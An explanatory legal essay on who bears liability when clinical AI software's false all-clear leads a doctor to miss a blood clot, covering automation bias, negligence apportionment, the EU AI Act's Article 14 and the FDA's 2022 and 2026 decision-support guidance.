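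In a negligence claim, mitigation of this kind does little to reduce damages. Compensation depends on the patient's loss, not on how blameworthy the doctor was, so a momentary lapse can cost millions. The evidence might still help an American doctor resist punitive damages, which generally require something worse than carelessness.

Apportionment divides the compensation among those at fault. In the earlier $1 million example, the court assigned 30% of the responsibility to the doctor and 45% to the hospital. Suppose the court moves 20 percentage points from the doctor to the hospital because of evidence about the hospital's working conditions. If the doctor is a contractor, the doctor's insurer pays $100,000 instead of $300,000. If the doctor is a hospital employee, the hospital pays $750,000 either way. The patient receives the full $1 million in both cases.

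The research supports this use of the evidence better than it supports a complete excuse. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, training, workload and screen design among the causes of automation bias, and the doctor controls only some of these. According to Payne, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, argued for "shared liability" when he criticised the FSMB's 2024 guidance.

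### Stronger claims against hospitals and developers

Experiments on groups of doctors are weak evidence about one doctor's decision but good evidence about a hospital's policy, which affects many doctors and thousands of patients. The hospital decides in advance, without a patient waiting, how many scans each doctor must review, and it can measure how many errors its doctors miss. If it sets a pace too fast for anyone to check the scans properly, it can't easily claim to be surprised by the missed clots. An article from the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk suggests that someone in a hospital's procurement team surely owes patients and doctors a duty to assess an AI tool, understand it and arrange continual monitoring.

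The patient must still prove that a slower pace would have made a difference. Let *c* be the doctors' catch rate at the hospital's pace and *s* their higher catch rate at a reasonable pace. If doctors would catch everything at the slower pace that they catch at the faster one, the chance that it would have saved a patient whose clot they missed is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If the catch rate is 30% at the hospital's pace and would be 60% at a reasonable pace, the chance that a missed clot would have been caught at the reasonable pace is 43%, and on these figures alone the patient loses. If the catch rate at the reasonable pace would be 80%, the chance is 71% and the patient wins. A hospital could therefore run an unsafe system and still defeat many individual claims, unless the scan shows that the clot was easy to see.

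The claim against a developer would be that the software's design encouraged doctors to rely on it too much. Suppose the clot software displays "no pulmonary embolism" in a large green box, but its error rate appears only in the manual. The developer will say that it told doctors in the manual to check the images. That answer is weak if the developer could foresee that hurried doctors would read the box without checking the images.

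A cheap alternative would be to open the images first, then display "no clot detected, not yet confirmed by a radiologist" with the error rate beside it. To show that this design was safer, the patient's expert could test doctors on both screens with planted errors. Doctors would need to catch more of the errors with the alternative screen, and wrongly override correct findings no more often, or only slightly more often. The developer's best reply is that doctors have to rely on software to benefit from it, and that a screen full of warnings could teach them to ignore correct findings.

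### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly mentions automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. That oversight must aim to reduce risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to override its output and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

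These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms the later date in the enacted law, and gives 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* states that the AI Act will apply on top of existing device law. However, a separate proposal to change that device law would spare manufacturers nearly all of the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026).

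Even when Article 14 applies, it may not help the emergency doctor much. It makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the hospital controls the workload. Article 26 requires hospitals and other deployers of high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that hospitals should also have to address the causes of automation bias that they control.

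Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to post a notice. An on-screen warning saying "Beware of automation bias" probably wouldn't help doctors catch many more errors, since even 20 hours of training left physicians vulnerable to flawed advice. But it would let the developer's lawyer argue that the doctor had been warned. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want regulators to read Article 14 as requiring measures that work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses empirical evaluation of human oversight as one way to check whether they do. For clot software, that could mean measuring how often doctors catch planted errors.

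Article 14 may be more useful to patients than to doctors. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a court presumes a product defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient could argue that Article 14 is such a requirement and that a screen designed without regard to automation bias breaches it, though no court has yet ruled on this.

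### The FDA's guidance in 2022 and 2026

In the United States, the FDA considers automation bias when deciding which decision support to regulate. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from the rules on medical devices. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
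3. It supports a health professional's decision.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the recommendation itself.

The 2022 guidance on these criteria survives in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript whose title gives the wrong year. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The main differences concern how far the agency trusts professionals to check what the software tells them:

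| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4 |
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3; a single output may make the bias more likely | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria; warning about single outputs removed |
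| Risk scores for a specific disease | Fail criterion 3 | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some, such as a score for future heart disease, but will for a score covering the next 24 hours |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Fail criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review |
| Image analysis | Regulated as a device | Regulated as a device |

Lawyers describe the change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental overall and says software giving a single recommendation can now fall outside the device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, argue that such software still fails the legal test and that the FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules. Their reading fits the text better, and it means the FDA could start enforcing the rules without a new law. They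 also note that the FDA made the January changes without seeking public comment, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The criticism is fair, but later experiments with doctors support the concern, and the FDA could have used them to justify keeping its warning about single recommendations.

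The revision affects software that works from text, but not the clot software, which analyses images. The FDA's examples of single-recommendation software that it will leave unregulated include software that proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment and software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory results. The agency expects a health professional to review, revise and finalise the output of both. The reasoning dates from the 2016 law. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who spoke to Payne, said Congress saw no need to regulate this kind of software because the decision remained firmly the physician's.

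A regulator may treat a tool as lower-risk because doctors review its output, without knowing how well they review it. Suppose software is wrong 5% of the time. A regulator that assumes doctors will catch 80% of these errors would expect 1% of outputs to contain an error that reaches patients. If doctors catch only 40%, the figure is 3%, three times what the regulator expected.

A regulator that relies on human review should therefore ask for evidence that the review works. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Without such evidence, a court should not infer from the lack of regulation that a careful doctor could have caught the error. Nor can the doctor claim that the FDA had vouched for software it never examined. If the developer avoided regulation by saying that doctors could review the output independently, the patient could use that claim against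 it, and the developer should have to explain why its screen made such a review impractical.

### Three versions of the missed clot

Small changes to the missed-clot case can change who is likely to be liable. No court appears to have decided a case like these, so the likely results are based on analysis rather than precedent.

**Ample time and a visible clot.** The department is quiet, and the doctor has an hour but never opens the images or calls the radiologist. A competent emergency doctor would have recognised the clot. The doctor has probably breached the standard of care in England, Australia and the United States. Automation bias would explain the failure but not excuse it. A board might accept the bias as mitigation if the doctor had since changed how they work. If the hospital employs the doctor, it would pay the compensation. The developer would probably owe nothing if it had disclosed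 the error rate prominently and the software had performed as described.

If a hospital requires a doctor to confirm the software's readings at a rate of 80 scans an hour, the doctor has 45 seconds for each scan, or 0.15 seconds for each image in a 300-image scan. If the doctor then misses a clot that they would have seen with more time, the patient's best claim is against the hospital. The research on automation bias would help to show that the hospital should have expected such misses.

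The doctor has a good chance of avoiding liability, especially if they told managers the pace was unsafe. In *Wilsher*, one judge said courts should make allowances for doctors working in "battle conditions", but he had emergencies in mind, not a routine managers chose. A licensing board could still ask why the doctor kept signing off scans they had no time to review.

Suppose the doctor examines the images carefully, but the clot is so faint that most radiologists would miss it even without the software. The doctor is probably not liable. Even if the doctor should have phoned the radiologist, the call would probably have made no difference. The doctor escapes liability because the scan is hard to read, so automation bias is irrelevant.

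The doctor may still not be liable if most radiologists would find the clot unaided but miss it after seeing the false all-clear. But the patient then has an argument against the hospital or developer that made them all see the software's answer first. If the clot was too faint for most radiologists to find even unaided, and the software performed within its disclosed error rate, the patient may have no successful claim against anyone.
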